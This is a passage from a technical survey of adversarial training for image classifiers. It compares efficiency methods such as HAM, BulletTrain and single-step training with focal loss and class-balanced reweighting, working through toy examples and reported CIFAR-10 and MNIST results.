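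Raising M to 5 would reduce the saving in two ways. The formula becomes 5 + 6h, and h also rises because two more steps beat more images. The saving would be 29% on the first reading of the preprint's figures if those steps beat no additional images, and 22% if they beat every image that the full attack can beat.

Lin and colleagues say that HAM finds easy images with a low false positive rate. That seems generous, because on the same reading, the images it drops by mistake make up more than a fifth of all the images the full attack succeeds on. The effect of these mistakes on average robustness is unknown, because the tests of M cover only worst-class errors.

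### BulletTrain: sorting images before the attack

BulletTrain, the 2021 method of Hua and colleagues, avoids the three-step test by sorting images before the attack begins. It uses the model's output on the clean images, which TRADES and MART need anyway, so the sorting is almost free. There are three groups:

- Outliers, which the model misclassifies even when they are clean.
- Boundary examples, which it classifies correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked.
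- Robust examples, which it classifies correctly in both cases.

An image can change group as the model changes. Outliers are easy to spot, but separating the other two groups with certainty would require the attack that BulletTrain is meant to avoid. BulletTrain therefore uses a score called signed prediction variance, which is the variance of the model's class probabilities, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. The variance is large when one class has nearly all the probability and zero when every class is equally likely. With two classes, it equals (p − 0.5)², where p is the probability of either class.

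For the five toy cats, the score gives:

| Cat | Clean probability of cat | Signed prediction variance | True group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 0.08 | −0.174 | Outlier |
| Very near the boundary | 0.55 | 0.002 | Boundary |
| Beaten by the attack | 0.62 | 0.015 | Boundary |
| Barely safe under attack | 0.73 | 0.053 | Robust |
| Safe | 0.94 | 0.196 | Robust |

The order is right, but the score alone doesn't show where boundary examples end and robust ones begin. BulletTrain sets the cut-off by keeping a running estimate, F, of the share of robust images:

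F ← p · F + (1 − p) · γ · (share of the latest batch classified correctly after its attack)

In this formula, p sets how slowly the estimate changes, and γ (gamma) shrinks it as a precaution. With γ = 0.8 and a steady 60% of images surviving their attacks, F settles at 48%. BulletTrain then treats the 48% of images with the highest scores as robust and the other correctly classified ones as boundary examples.

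Shrinking the estimate with γ probably matters more than it seems to. Images in the robust group get few attack steps or none, so nearly all of them count as correct in the next estimate. Without γ, the estimate could keep rising, and BulletTrain would attack fewer and fewer images. Hua and colleagues found that values of γ from 0.65 to 0.9 made little difference to accuracy.

Boundary examples get the full ten steps, robust examples get at most two, and outliers get none. The two steps for robust examples are larger, at 0.85 of the budget each, so together they can reach the edge of the budget, which HAM's three small steps can't. All images also stay in the update, including the outliers, which the network trains on in clean form.

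### Does each group need the attack?

Before settling on these numbers, Hua and colleagues experimented on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They withheld the attack from one group of images at a time and gave each of the other two groups zero to seven steps. They sorted the images with a real ten-step attack so that sorting errors couldn't affect the result. With seven steps for every image, the model reached 90.6% robust accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack with 20 restarts.

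| Group with no attack steps | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Boundary examples | Below 40% |
| Robust examples | 89.2% |
| Outliers | About 1 point above the baseline |

Boundary examples clearly matter most. The gain from sparing the outliers is less certain, because it is the difference between the best of many combinations and a single baseline.

On CIFAR-10, Hua and colleagues used a much larger network, WRN-34-10, and combined BulletTrain with TRADES:

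| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, ten steps for every image | 84.92% | 56.61% | 1× |
| BulletTrain, ten steps for boundary examples and two for robust ones | 85.89% | 56.35% | 2.2× |
| BulletTrain, ten steps for boundary examples and none for robust ones | 87.50% | 52.10% | 2.7× |
| BulletTrain, three steps for boundary examples and two for robust ones | 86.66% | 55.93% | 3.0× |
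| TRADES, two steps for every image | 85.43% | 50.56% | 3.0× |
| TRADES, one step for every image | 93.94% | 4.48% | 3.7× |

The standard version cut a 45-hour run to about 20 hours and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.26 points. On average, 28% of images fell in the boundary group, 54% in the robust group and 18% in the outlier group. This gives 0.28 × 10 + 0.54 × 2 + 1, or about 4.9 passes per image instead of 11. The predicted speed-up is therefore about 2.3 times, close to the measured one. The two models also had nearly the same accuracy, 54.32% and 54.33%, under a 100-step PGD attack with ten restarts, which is reassuring but doesn't test other kinds of attack.

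The two rows with a speed-up of 3.0 are the best evidence for treating images differently. Both methods take the same time, but BulletTrain is 5.4 points more robust than training with a two-step attack on every image.

Leaving robust images unattacked lowered the result by 4.5 points compared with the original TRADES. Attacking each of them with two steps recovered nearly all of the loss. HAM skips training on its easy images for that epoch, which looks risky given this result, but it first tests every image with a short attack. BulletTrain relies on the clean output, so it can label a vulnerable image robust and then never attack it.

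With MART, the standard version of BulletTrain raised robust accuracy from 57.39% to 58.74% and ran 1.9 times as fast. Since MART's accuracy under PGD can be misleading, the speedup is more convincing than the gain in robustness.

HAM and BulletTrain differ most in how they handle clean images that the model misclassifies. BulletTrain uses one pass on each, while HAM runs the full attack, which takes 11. If 18% of HAM's images were of this kind, as in the TRADES run, skipping their attacks would lower its average from 6.7 passes to about 4.9, which would match BulletTrain. It might also undo some of HAM's improvement in fairness, since weak classes such as cats have many of these images. Hua and colleagues report only average accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether it would.

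### Friendly adversarial training: stopping once the model fails

Unlike early dropping, friendly adversarial training, a method from 2020, saves computation on images that the model misclassifies before the attack ends. It stops attacking an image as soon as the model misclassifies it, or a few steps later, and trains on the altered image at that point. Images that withstand the attack go through every step.

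On the toy classifier with steps of 0.025, the attack pushes one correctly classified cat across the boundary at the third step. Friendly adversarial training can stop there and use the picture (0.525, 0.55), with a loss of 0.74. HAM takes a fourth step and uses (0.5, 0.575), with a loss of 0.85. The difference is larger for the cat that the model misclassifies before any attack, whose loss is 2.49 if the attack never starts and 3.24 if it finishes. Friendly adversarial training therefore produces a lower loss on images that may have the wrong label.

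| Image | HAM | BulletTrain | Friendly adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | Full attack | No attack, trains on the clean image | Attack stops at once or soon after |
| Beaten within three steps | Full attack | Usually a full attack | Attack stops once beaten or soon after |
| Beaten later | Three steps, then dropped | Usually a full attack | Attack stops once beaten or soon after |
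| Never beaten | Three steps, then dropped | Usually two large steps or none | Full attack |

Based on the preprint's figures for CIFAR-10, stopping at the first misclassification would take at most 7.8 passes per image, saving about 30% or more. This saving shrinks as the model becomes more robust and fewer attacks end early, while HAM's saving grows.

Stopping early also means training on weaker adversarial examples. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* argues that a related method, adversarial training with early stopping, may attack hard images too weakly and so limit how robust the model can become. In the comparison by Hitaj and colleagues, friendly adversarial training finished only 0.3 points behind ordinary adversarial training, so any such limit was hardly visible.

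### Attacking only part of the data

Attacking only a fixed share of the images and training on clean versions of the rest also saves computation. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) runs a simple attack on the whole training set, picks out the images most prone to attack, and restricts adversarial training to those. It reports comparable robustness and training 2 to 3.5 times as fast.

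Counting attack steps can badly overstate this kind of saving. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* attacks a quarter of each batch, mostly images near the decision boundary, and also trains on the clean version of every image. By the earlier count, this should take about 3.8 passes instead of 11, saving roughly two thirds. But the measured time on CIFAR-10 fell by 22%, from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes. The paper still describes the result as nearly a twofold reduction.

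A newer method chooses images by how unstable the model's output is around them. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, alter each image in ways that shouldn't change its label, such as flipping it or erasing a patch, then divide the change in the logits by the change in the image to get a score. They prefer this score to a margin because a model can be confident about an image and still give a very different output on very similar images. They attack the 20% or 30% of each batch with the highest scores.

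| Training method on CIFAR-10 | Share attacked | Robust accuracy, 50-step PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 100% | 36.09% | 18.7 minutes |
| Random selection | 20% | 31.95% | not reported |
| Margin-based selection | 20% | 31.92% | 99.9 minutes |
| Stability-based selection | 20% | 38.49% | 16.1 minutes |

Stability-based selection saved only 14% of the time here. The reported saving on CIFAR-100 is 57%, but something other than the attack probably slowed the baseline there. Ordinary adversarial training took twice as long on CIFAR-100, even though the network and the number of training images were the same, while the new method took about 16 minutes on both datasets.

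The robustness gain is also hard to interpret. An accuracy of 36% is far below the 53% that Rice and colleagues got from the same architecture with early stopping, so the baseline may not have trained for long enough. If so, the gain may not hold in a full training run.

The two studies also reached different results on margins. In the earlier one, choosing images near the boundary gave 40.25% under a 40-step attack, compared with 30.23% for random selection. Asante and colleagues found no difference between the two methods, and their version of margin-based selection took five times as long as attacking every example. Until somebody reconciles these results, it isn't safe to assume that nearness to the boundary is a good criterion for choosing a subset.

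Pruning goes further and removes images from training altogether. *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022) looks for a small subset that gives nearly the same training objective as the full dataset. The attack stays the same, so the method works with any kind of perturbation. However, *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation* (2025) points out that most pruning methods have to train on the full dataset or solve a complex optimisation problem before removing anything. That cancels the saving unless people reuse the subset for later runs. It also isn't obvious which images to remove, since Lee and colleagues improved robustness by pruning the hard ones.

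### One attack step for every image

Single-step training keeps all the images and shortens the attack to one large step. This reduces the passes per image from 11 to two, saving 82% of the computation before overheads, which is more than early dropping could save with M = 3.

The weakness of single-step training is catastrophic overfitting. Within a few epochs, the model's accuracy under multi-step attacks can fall to almost zero, while its accuracy under the single-step attack rises, sometimes above its accuracy on clean images. Robust overfitting, by contrast, is a gradual decline. The 4.48% for single-step TRADES in the BulletTrain table looks like such a collapse, and the figure for single-step MART was even lower, at 0.20%.

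In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested where a collapsed model fails by attacking it with single steps of different sizes. Accuracy stayed high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply for a smaller step of 2/255. Because the training attack always moved inputs by the same amount, the model had learned to classify them correctly where the attack landed but still made errors between there and the original input. An attack with several smaller steps finds these errors.

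Their remedy varies the step size. It compares the gradient at the start of the step with the gradient at the end, both of which training computes anyway:

step size = 0.02 / (1 − v), up to a limit of twice the budget

Here v is 1 if the gradient hasn't changed and falls as the gradient turns away from its original direction. At v = 0.5 the step is about 10/255, and at v = 0 it is about 5/255. The method averages v over recent batches and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and the resulting step size, so the attack rarely produces the same perturbation twice.

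CIFAR-10 is an easy test for single-step methods, since the step size stayed at its limit for almost the whole run. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, the new method reached 35.5% under AutoAttack, while two earlier remedies for catastrophic overfitting ended at 1.9%. Teymourian and colleagues found no settings that made the earlier methods work on PathMNIST without doing much worse on other datasets.

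*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty low-compute methods using the same network, schedule and data. This table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results with ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. The baseline is PGD training with weight averaging, which smooths the network's parameters over time. Weight averaging improved the robustness of ordinary adversarial training by about 6 points.

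| Method | How it tries to prevent collapse | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training with weight averaging | Multi-step attack | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 seconds |
| NuAT | Penalises inconsistent predictions | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 seconds |
| LIET | Removes label information | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 seconds |
| FGSM-RS-CS | Random start and smoother convergence | 48.64% ± 0.38 | 1,824 seconds |
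| FGSM-RS | Random start | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 seconds |
| ELLE | Encourages a locally linear loss | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 2,943 seconds |

LIET saves 63% of the time and loses half a point of robustness under a much stricter test than those used on HAM or BulletTrain. It also performed well on harder datasets, matching the baseline on Tiny-ImageNet in 40% of the time. NuAT performed poorly on them, reaching 14.4% on CIFAR-100 compared with the baseline's 26.9%. The large spread in ELLE's results means that at least one of its three runs failed badly, so anyone using a single-step method should check the finished model with a multi-step attack.

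For average robustness, a good single-step method now saves more computation than the estimated 26% that HAM saves, and the evidence for it is better. HAM can add little to such a method, because a one-step attack has no later steps to skip. When Lin and colleagues tried an early single-step method, an epoch took only 16 seconds, but the method was less fair than HAM. Its worst-class robust error was 86.3%, which was slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training and 22 points worse than HAM. Pan and Yao don't break their results down by class, so it is unclear whether the newer methods share this problem.

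## How does this differ from focal loss?

Focal loss is a version of cross-entropy that makes easy examples count for less. It doesn't use attack steps or a burn-in period, only the probability p that the model gives the correct class:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ · ln p

The second part, −ln p, is ordinary cross-entropy. The factor (1 − p)^γ shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident in the right answer, and γ (gamma) sets how fast. At γ = 0 the factor is always 1, so the loss is just cross-entropy. At γ = 2, the usual choice, the factor reduces the loss by 99% when p = 0.9, by 75% when p = 0.5 and by 19% when p = 0.1.

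### The problem in object detection

In *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) designed focal loss for one-stage detectors, which classify about 100,000 candidate regions in each picture without first narrowing them down. Background regions can outnumber objects by 1,000 to one. Each easy background region adds only a small loss, but together these losses can outweigh those from the objects.

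Suppose a picture has 1,000 background regions with p = 0.9 and one object with p = 0.1. Under cross-entropy, the background losses add up to 105 and the object's loss is 2.3, or 2% of the total. Under focal loss with γ = 2, these become 1.05 and 1.87, so the object accounts for 64% of the total.

On COCO, a standard detection benchmark, a detector trained with focal loss reached an average precision of 34.0, compared with 31.1 for the best class-weighted cross-entropy. On a larger network, focal loss also beat online hard example mining, by 36.0 to 32.8. Hard example mining discards easy regions, as HAM discards easy images, whereas focal loss keeps easy regions but gives them small weights. Shrivastava and colleagues had found that discarding easy regions helped, but their comparison was with keeping those regions at full weight.

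Lin, Goyal and colleagues also tried a hinge loss, which is zero once the correct class's probability p is high enough, but training was unstable. The exact shape of focal loss mattered less, since a different formula with a similar curve reached an average precision of 33.8 to 33.9.

### Why the factor isn't an ordinary weight

A fixed weight multiplies an example's loss and its gradient by the same number. Focal loss doesn't, because its factor changes whenever p changes.

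Let z be the correct class's logit. Raising z slightly raises p at a rate of p(1 − p), and cross-entropy changes with p at a rate of −1/p. The gradient of cross-entropy on z is therefore −(1 − p), and a fixed weight w makes it −w(1 − p). For focal loss, the product rule adds a second term:

d(focal loss)/dz = −(1 − p)^γ · [(1 − p) + γ · p · (−ln p)]

The first term in the square brackets is what a fixed weight would give. The second arises because raising p also shrinks the factor. With γ = 2, the gradients have these sizes:

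| p | Factor | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with the factor as a fixed weight | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.298 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.900 | 0.729 | 1.102 |

The extra term nearly triples the gradient at p = 0.9 and raises it by about half at p = 0.1. In the last row, focal loss has a smaller value than cross-entropy but a larger gradient, as it does whenever p is below about 0.3. Judging focal loss by the factor alone therefore underestimates the gradient from hard examples.

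GAIRAT's weights behave like fixed weights, because a count of attack steps is a whole number with no gradient. HAM's published algorithm calculates the weights first and then updates the network, which suggests that it treats them as fixed too.

*Adversarial Focal Loss* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2022) also uses a fixed multiplier, but its method is for keypoint detection, not for defending against attacks. Keypoint detection is the task of locating points such as elbows and knees in a picture. It has no class probability to put into focal loss, so a second network, called a discriminator, learns to tell the model's predictions from correct annotations. Predictions that the discriminator rates as worse get a higher difficulty score, and their loss counts more. "Adversarial" refers to the contest between the two networks.

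The method raised average precision on COCO keypoints by 1.5 to 2.0 points, but results were slightly worse on large objects, which are usually easy. In a small test on CIFAR-100 without attacks, it raised accuracy from 82.14% to 82.86%, while ordinary focal loss raised it to 82.38%. Using both lowered it to 81.83%, possibly because easy examples then received too little weight.

### Focal loss on attacked images

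In adversarial training, focal loss uses the p computed on the attacked image. Focal loss and cross-entropy both rise as p falls, so the same altered image maximises both. The PGD steps are also identical, because the two losses' pixel gradients differ only by a positive factor and PGD uses only their sign. Focal loss therefore changes only how the network learns from the finished attack.

The next table shows this for the five toy cats, with the usual budget of 0.1. Each figure is a cat's share of the total gradient on the correct logit, which is a fairer comparison than weights alone. GAIRAT uses λ = 0 and a ten-step attack, and HAM drops images after three steps out of four.

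| Cat | Cross-entropy | Focal loss, γ = 2 | GAIRAT | HAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 34.9% | 47.6% | 59.9% | 44.1% |
| Very near the boundary | 23.5% | 24.4% | 39.5% | 29.6% |
| Beaten by the attack | 20.9% | 18.2% | 0.6% | 26.3% |
| Barely safe under attack | 16.4% | 9.5% | 0.001% | 0% |
| Safe | 4.3% | 0.2% | 0.0003% | 0% |

Focal loss reduces weights much less sharply than GAIRAT in this example. It gives the safe cat almost no weight, but the barely safe one still gets almost a tenth of the total. That could matter under AutoAttack, because a barely safe image has little margin against a stronger attack.

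| | Focal loss | Distance-based weights | HAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Probability of the correct class after the attack | Attack steps needed to cross the boundary (GAIRAT), or the gap between two class probabilities (MAIL) | Whether the attack succeeds within a few steps, then how sharply the logits change |
| Do easy examples keep any weight? | Yes, but little when the model is confident | Yes, though often almost none | No, until the model fails the short attack on them again |
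| Does it save computation? | No, it needs the finished attack | No, GAIRAT and the main version of MAIL need the full attack | Yes, it stops the attack on easy examples |
| What happens to mislabelled inputs? | A factor near 1 if the model rejects the label | Usually a large weight | Usually kept, with a weight that doesn't depend directly on the size of the error |

Unlike MAIL's probability gap, the focal factor doesn't show whether the model's prediction is right, because it depends only on the correct class's probability.

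Mislabelled images are a problem for all three approaches. Lin, Goyal and colleagues describe focal loss as the opposite of a robust loss, which would reduce the influence of examples with large errors. If the first cat in the toy example is really a dog, focal loss raises its share of the gradient from 35% to 48%, but mainly by shrinking the gradients of the other images. As p approaches zero, the gradient of focal loss approaches 1, the same as for cross-entropy, so focal loss doesn't much increase the absolute gradient from an extreme labelling error.

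The imbalance that focal loss corrects is also smaller on CIFAR-10 than in object detection, since Lee and Chung counted only about four easy images for each hard one. In the toy example, four safe cats have a combined gradient of 0.48 under attack and one beaten cat has 0.57, so cross-entropy already gives the hard example more than half of the total.

### MART: weighting only the stability penalty

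Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, introduced MART, which falls between ordinary adversarial training and focal loss. They start from the observation that, strictly speaking, an image can only become an adversarial example if the model classifies it correctly when clean. MART therefore treats images differently according to how well the model does on the clean version. Its loss has two parts:

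a form of cross-entropy on the attacked image + λ · (1 − p_clean) · KL(clean predictions, attacked predictions)

The second part of MART's loss is a consistency term, which penalises the attack's effect on the model's predictions, much like the penalty in TRADES. MART multiplies this term by 1 − p, the focal factor with γ = 1, except that p is the probability of the correct class on the clean image. The cross-entropy part has no such factor, so easy images keep their full weight there. MART saves no computation, because both parts need the finished attack.

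On the toy classifier, the factor falls from 0.92 for the cat that the model misclassifies even before the attack to 0.06 for the safe cat. But the misclassified cat has a smaller penalty than the cat very near the boundary (0.018 compared with 0.036, before multiplying by λ) because, as with VIR, the attack has little left to change. A mislabelled image may therefore have little influence through the consistency term, although its cross-entropy loss is still large.

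### Adversarial training with focal loss

Lin, Ji and colleagues cite focal loss among the methods that inspired HAM, but their 2023 preprint doesn't use it as a baseline. There seems to be no direct comparison of the two, and the toy calculations can't show which would work better on a real network.

In *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) combined focal loss with adversarial training on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, in which the largest class has 50 times as many images as the smallest. They trained a large network, WRN-34-10, for 80 epochs using a five-step PGD attack with a maximum perturbation of 8/255. They used focal loss, with γ = 2, only to update the network. The paper also reports results for a class-balanced version of focal loss, which gives extra weight to classes with few images.

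| Training loss | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 62.33% | 29.30% | 28.15% |
| Focal loss | 62.07% | 30.73% | 28.12% |
| Class-balanced focal loss | 64.33% | 34.53% | 29.01% |

Focal loss gained 1.4 points under PGD and nothing under AutoAttack. The class-balanced version gained 5.2 points under PGD but less than one under AutoAttack. GAIRAT and MAIL show the same pattern, though the effect is smaller for plain focal loss. Wu and colleagues used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks because they had found that the other two added little, so the full version might give slightly lower scores.

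The test doesn't isolate the effect of the focal factor, because the focal loss run also replaced the usual softmax loss with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Kanai and colleagues found that a loss of this general kind can improve robustness on its own. Separating the two effects would require a run that uses binary cross-entropy without the focal factor.

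This change can also affect the attack. When Wu and colleagues used class-balanced focal loss only to generate the training attacks, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 26.78% to 21.07%. Using it only to update the network gave 27.77%, and using it for both gave 27.94%. With a softmax loss, neither a class weight nor the focal factor would change PGD's steps, so the large drop suggests that the class-balanced version used binary losses too.

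The gains under PGD may partly reflect the size of the logits. Wu and colleagues multiplied the weights in a trained model's last layer by different constants, which doesn't change its predictions. Accuracy under AutoAttack stayed the same, but accuracy under PGD was lowest near the original scale and rose as the weights were scaled up or down. This is because PGD can fail when logits are either too small or too large.

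Focal loss could plausibly lead to small logits. At p = 0.9, its gradient is only 3% of cross-entropy's, so training does little to make the network more confident beyond that point. Small logits would make the model look more robust under PGD than it is, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation for focal loss.

### The case for giving easy examples more weight

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Well-Classified Examples are Underestimated in Classification with Deep Neural Networks*, argue that even ordinary cross-entropy neglects easy examples. Its gradient shrinks as p approaches 1, so these examples contribute less to the features that all images share, and the model has little incentive to widen their margins. Their alternative, encouraging loss, adds a bonus for confident correct answers:

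encouraging loss = −ln p + ln(1 − p)

The bonus becomes steeper as p rises and exactly offsets cross-entropy's shrinking gradient, so the gradient on the correct logit always has size 1. At p = 0.9, that is 10 times the gradient of cross-entropy and about 345 times that of focal loss. In practice, the method limits the logarithm to keep it finite, and milder versions replace the steepest part of the bonus with a straight line.

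The results on clean images are fairly convincing. Encouraging loss raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.49% to 76.43%. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10, froze the features and retrained only the last layer with cross-entropy. Features learned with encouraging loss gave 92.98% accuracy, compared with 91.69% for features learned with cross-entropy.

Focal loss did worse than cross-entropy on iNaturalist 2018, an unbalanced dataset of 8,142 species, with 62.9% accuracy against 64.3%. Encouraging loss reached 65.8%. A "halted" focal loss, which restores the gradient of cross-entropy once p exceeds 0.5, reached 63.6%.

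On COCO detection, halted focal loss scored 34.60 and ordinary focal loss scored 34.45. This near tie is surprising, because restoring the gradient of easy examples should have brought back the problem that focal loss was meant to solve.

The evidence on adversarial training is much weaker. Zhao and colleagues tested it only on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and only with the attacks used in training. Some attacks limited the change to each pixel, and others limited the L2 (straight-line) distance between the original and altered images.

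| Attack during training and testing | Test budget | Cross-entropy | Encouraging loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, change per pixel | 0.3 | 79.72% | 90.03% |
| PGD, L2 distance | 1 | 93.88% | 94.36% |
| PGD, L2 distance | 3 | 10.83% | 76.22% |
| PGD, L2 distance | 10 | 0.01% | 76.22% |
| PGD, L2 distance | 30 | 0.01% | 76.22% |

The last row can't reflect real robustness. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, so no two images can be more than 28 (the square root of 784) apart in L2 distance. With a budget of 30, an attacker could turn any digit into any other and should succeed every time. PGD must have failed for some reason other than robustness, and the fact that the figure is the same for budgets of 3 and 30 is a strong sign of gradient masking. Encouraging loss keeps pushing confident predictions further, so very large logits and vanishing gradients are a likely cause.

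The per-pixel result is at least possible, but the cross-entropy model seems to have been far from fully trained. It reached only 94.3% on clean digits, compared with 99.4% for the ordinary MNIST baseline. Encouraging loss has larger gradients and may have learned faster in a short run, so a longer run or a retuned learning rate could reduce the 10-point gain.

Zhao and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on the adversarially trained models because it was too slow, but they did run it on models trained on clean images. Encouraging loss raised those models' accuracy under attack from 74.89% to 79.31% with a per-pixel budget of 0.1 and from 5.04% to 7.59% with a budget of 0.2. At 0.3, accuracy was zero with or without encouraging loss.

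The minimum weights in VIR and local reweighting are better evidence that easy images matter for robustness, since they improved accuracy under AutoAttack. But these minimums only kept easy images from losing nearly all their influence. Neither method gave easy images more weight than ordinary adversarial training does, so the benefit of doing that remains untested under a strong attack.

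## How does this differ from class-balanced reweighting?

Focal loss weights an image by how well the model classifies it, whereas class-balanced reweighting gives all images of a class the same weight, based on how many training images the class has. Researchers use class-balanced reweighting when some classes are much rarer than others.

### Weights from class counts

The simplest class weight is inverse frequency, or 1/n for a class with n training images. An image from a class of 50 then counts 100 times as much as one from a class of 5,000, so the two classes have equal total weight.

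In 2019, Cui and colleagues proposed a gentler version. They reasoned that each new image of a class overlaps more with the ones already there. If the first image counts as 1, the second counts as β, the third as β², and so on. The sum is the class's effective number of images:

E = 1 + β + β² + … + βⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β)

The class weight is 1/E, or (1 − β)/(1 − βⁿ). The choice of β makes a large difference:

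| β | Effective number, 5,000 images | Effective number, 50 images | Weight of a rare image relative to a common one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 39.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.999 | 993 | 48.8 | 20.4 |
| 0.9999 | 3,935 | 49.9 | 78.9 |
| Approaching 1 | 5,000 | 50 | 100, the same as inverse frequency |

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in every class, so both formulas give all ten classes the same weight. Class-balanced reweighting is then identical to ordinary adversarial training, so it can't reduce the large gap in robust error that Xu and colleagues found between cars and cats.

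Rarity and difficulty are therefore separate problems, and they can offset each other. Wu and colleagues found that birds, cats and deer had the lowest robust accuracy on balanced CIFAR-10. They then trained on a version in which each class has fewer images than the one before. Accuracy on cats rose, although a dataset built this way usually has only about 1,400 cat images. Cats still outnumbered six other classes, which biased the model towards predicting "cat". Class-balanced weights would reduce that advantage by giving a cat less weight than a truck, which is rarer in this dataset but easier to classify.

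### Helping a rare class at a common one's expense

In *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which five classes had 5,000 images each and five had 50 each. Clean accuracy was about twice as high on the common classes as on the rare ones with ordinary training, and 16 times as high with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network had zero clean accuracy on three of the rare classes.

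They then trained on two classes at a time, such as 5,000 cat images and 50 horse images, and varied the weight on each horse image relative to each cat image from 1:1 to 200:1.

| Accuracy | Weights 1:1 | Weights 150:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Horses, clean | 0% | About 60% |
| Horses, under attack | 0% | About 50% |
| Cats, clean | 100% | About 60% |
| Cats, under attack | 100% | About 50% |

With equal weights, the model classified everything as a cat. With horses weighted 150:1 over cats, it did much better on horses, but its average accuracy under attack was still about 50%, no better than guessing. At 200:1, it did worse on cats than on horses. Three other pairs of classes showed a similar trade-off. In ordinary training, the same weights improved accuracy on the rare class and reduced it only slightly on the common one.

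Wang and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial training separates the classes poorly. A one-number version of their linear model shows the effect. Suppose the rare class is centred on −1 and the common class on +1, both with standard deviation σ. If there are K common examples for each rare one, and each rare example has weight ρ, the boundary that minimises the weighted error is:

b = ½ · σ² · ln(ρ/K)

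With K = 100 and equal weights, the boundary is at −2.3σ², on the rare class's side. Setting ρ to 100 moves it back to zero.

| | Well separated, σ = 0.5 | Overlapping, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary with equal weights | −0.58 | −2.30 |
| Rare-class error, equal weights | 19.8% | 90.4% |
| Rare-class error, weights 100:1 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Common-class error, equal weights | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
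| Common-class error, weights 100:1 | 2.3% | 15.9% |

Reweighting reduces performance on the common class about seven times as much when the classes overlap as when they don't. Plots of the networks' internal features showed more overlap between classes after adversarial training than after ordinary training.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. In the overlapping case, reweighting still cuts the average error from 45% to 16%, whereas the real experiment showed no average gain under attack. The formula applies to clean examples and assumes that the model has learned the exact distribution of each class, but a network can't learn much about horses from 50 pictures.

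Wang and colleagues' ten-class results suggest that the number of rare images matters a lot. The next table gives robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. The common-class figures are calculated from the other two columns.

| Images per rare class | Effective-number weights | Rare classes | Common classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | No | 14.2% | 59.7% | 37.0% |
| 500 | Yes | 42.2% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
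| 50 | No | 1.6% | 59.2% | 30.4% |
| 50 | Yes | 10.3% | 40.8% | 25.6% |

The rare classes gained 28 points when they had 500 images each, but only 9 when they had 50. The common classes lost 18 or 19 points in both cases. On SVHN, the same kind of weighting changed rare-class accuracy by less than half a point.

### When class weights stop mattering

Class weights can lose their influence once a network fits its training data. Wang and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that if the classes are separable, training for long enough leads to the same boundary whatever the weights. For a linear classifier, this is the widest-margin boundary of a support vector machine.

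The loss on a correctly classified example shrinks roughly like e^(−m), where m is its logit margin. Multiplying that loss by 100 is equivalent to reducing the margin by ln 100, or about 4.6. If training keeps increasing all the margins, a fixed difference of 4.6 eventually becomes negligible compared with them. The same argument applies to fixed instance weights.

Adversarially trained networks often leave thousands of attacked training images misclassified, so the weights keep their influence. Wang and colleagues added a loss that pulls features of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. On the dataset with 50 images per rare class, adding this loss to the same class weights raised rare-class robust accuracy from 3.4% to 11.7% and average accuracy from 28.3% to 30.0%. These gains support their explanation, but they tested only with PGD.

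### Weighting classes by difficulty

On balanced data, a method can instead set each class's weight by how badly the model performs on it. Fair robust learning (FRL), from Xu and colleagues, does this by fine-tuning a model that is already robust. It aims to keep each class's clean error and boundary error from exceeding the average by more than a tolerance, τ. In slightly simplified notation, Lin and colleagues give its objective as:

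R_nat + R_bndy + Σᵢ φᵢ · (R_nat,ᵢ − R_nat − τ) + Σᵢ ψᵢ · (R_bndy,ᵢ − R_bndy − τ)

R_nat is the average clean error, R_bndy is the average boundary error, and the versions with an i are the errors for class i. The multipliers φᵢ and ψᵢ rise while class i is over the limit. For example, if the average clean error is 15% and τ is 5 points, the limit is 20%, so a class with 33% error gains weight and a class with 18% error doesn't.

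FRL can also give a weak class a larger perturbation budget during training, which acts much like a larger weight. Suppose two equally spread classes are centred on −1 and +1, and attacks move the first by 0.3 and the second by 0.1 towards each other. The attacked centres are −0.7 and 0.9, so the boundary midway between them moves from 0 to 0.1, which enlarges the first class's region and shrinks the second's. *DAFA* (2024) analyses a two-class model of this effect and recommends larger budgets for harder classes.

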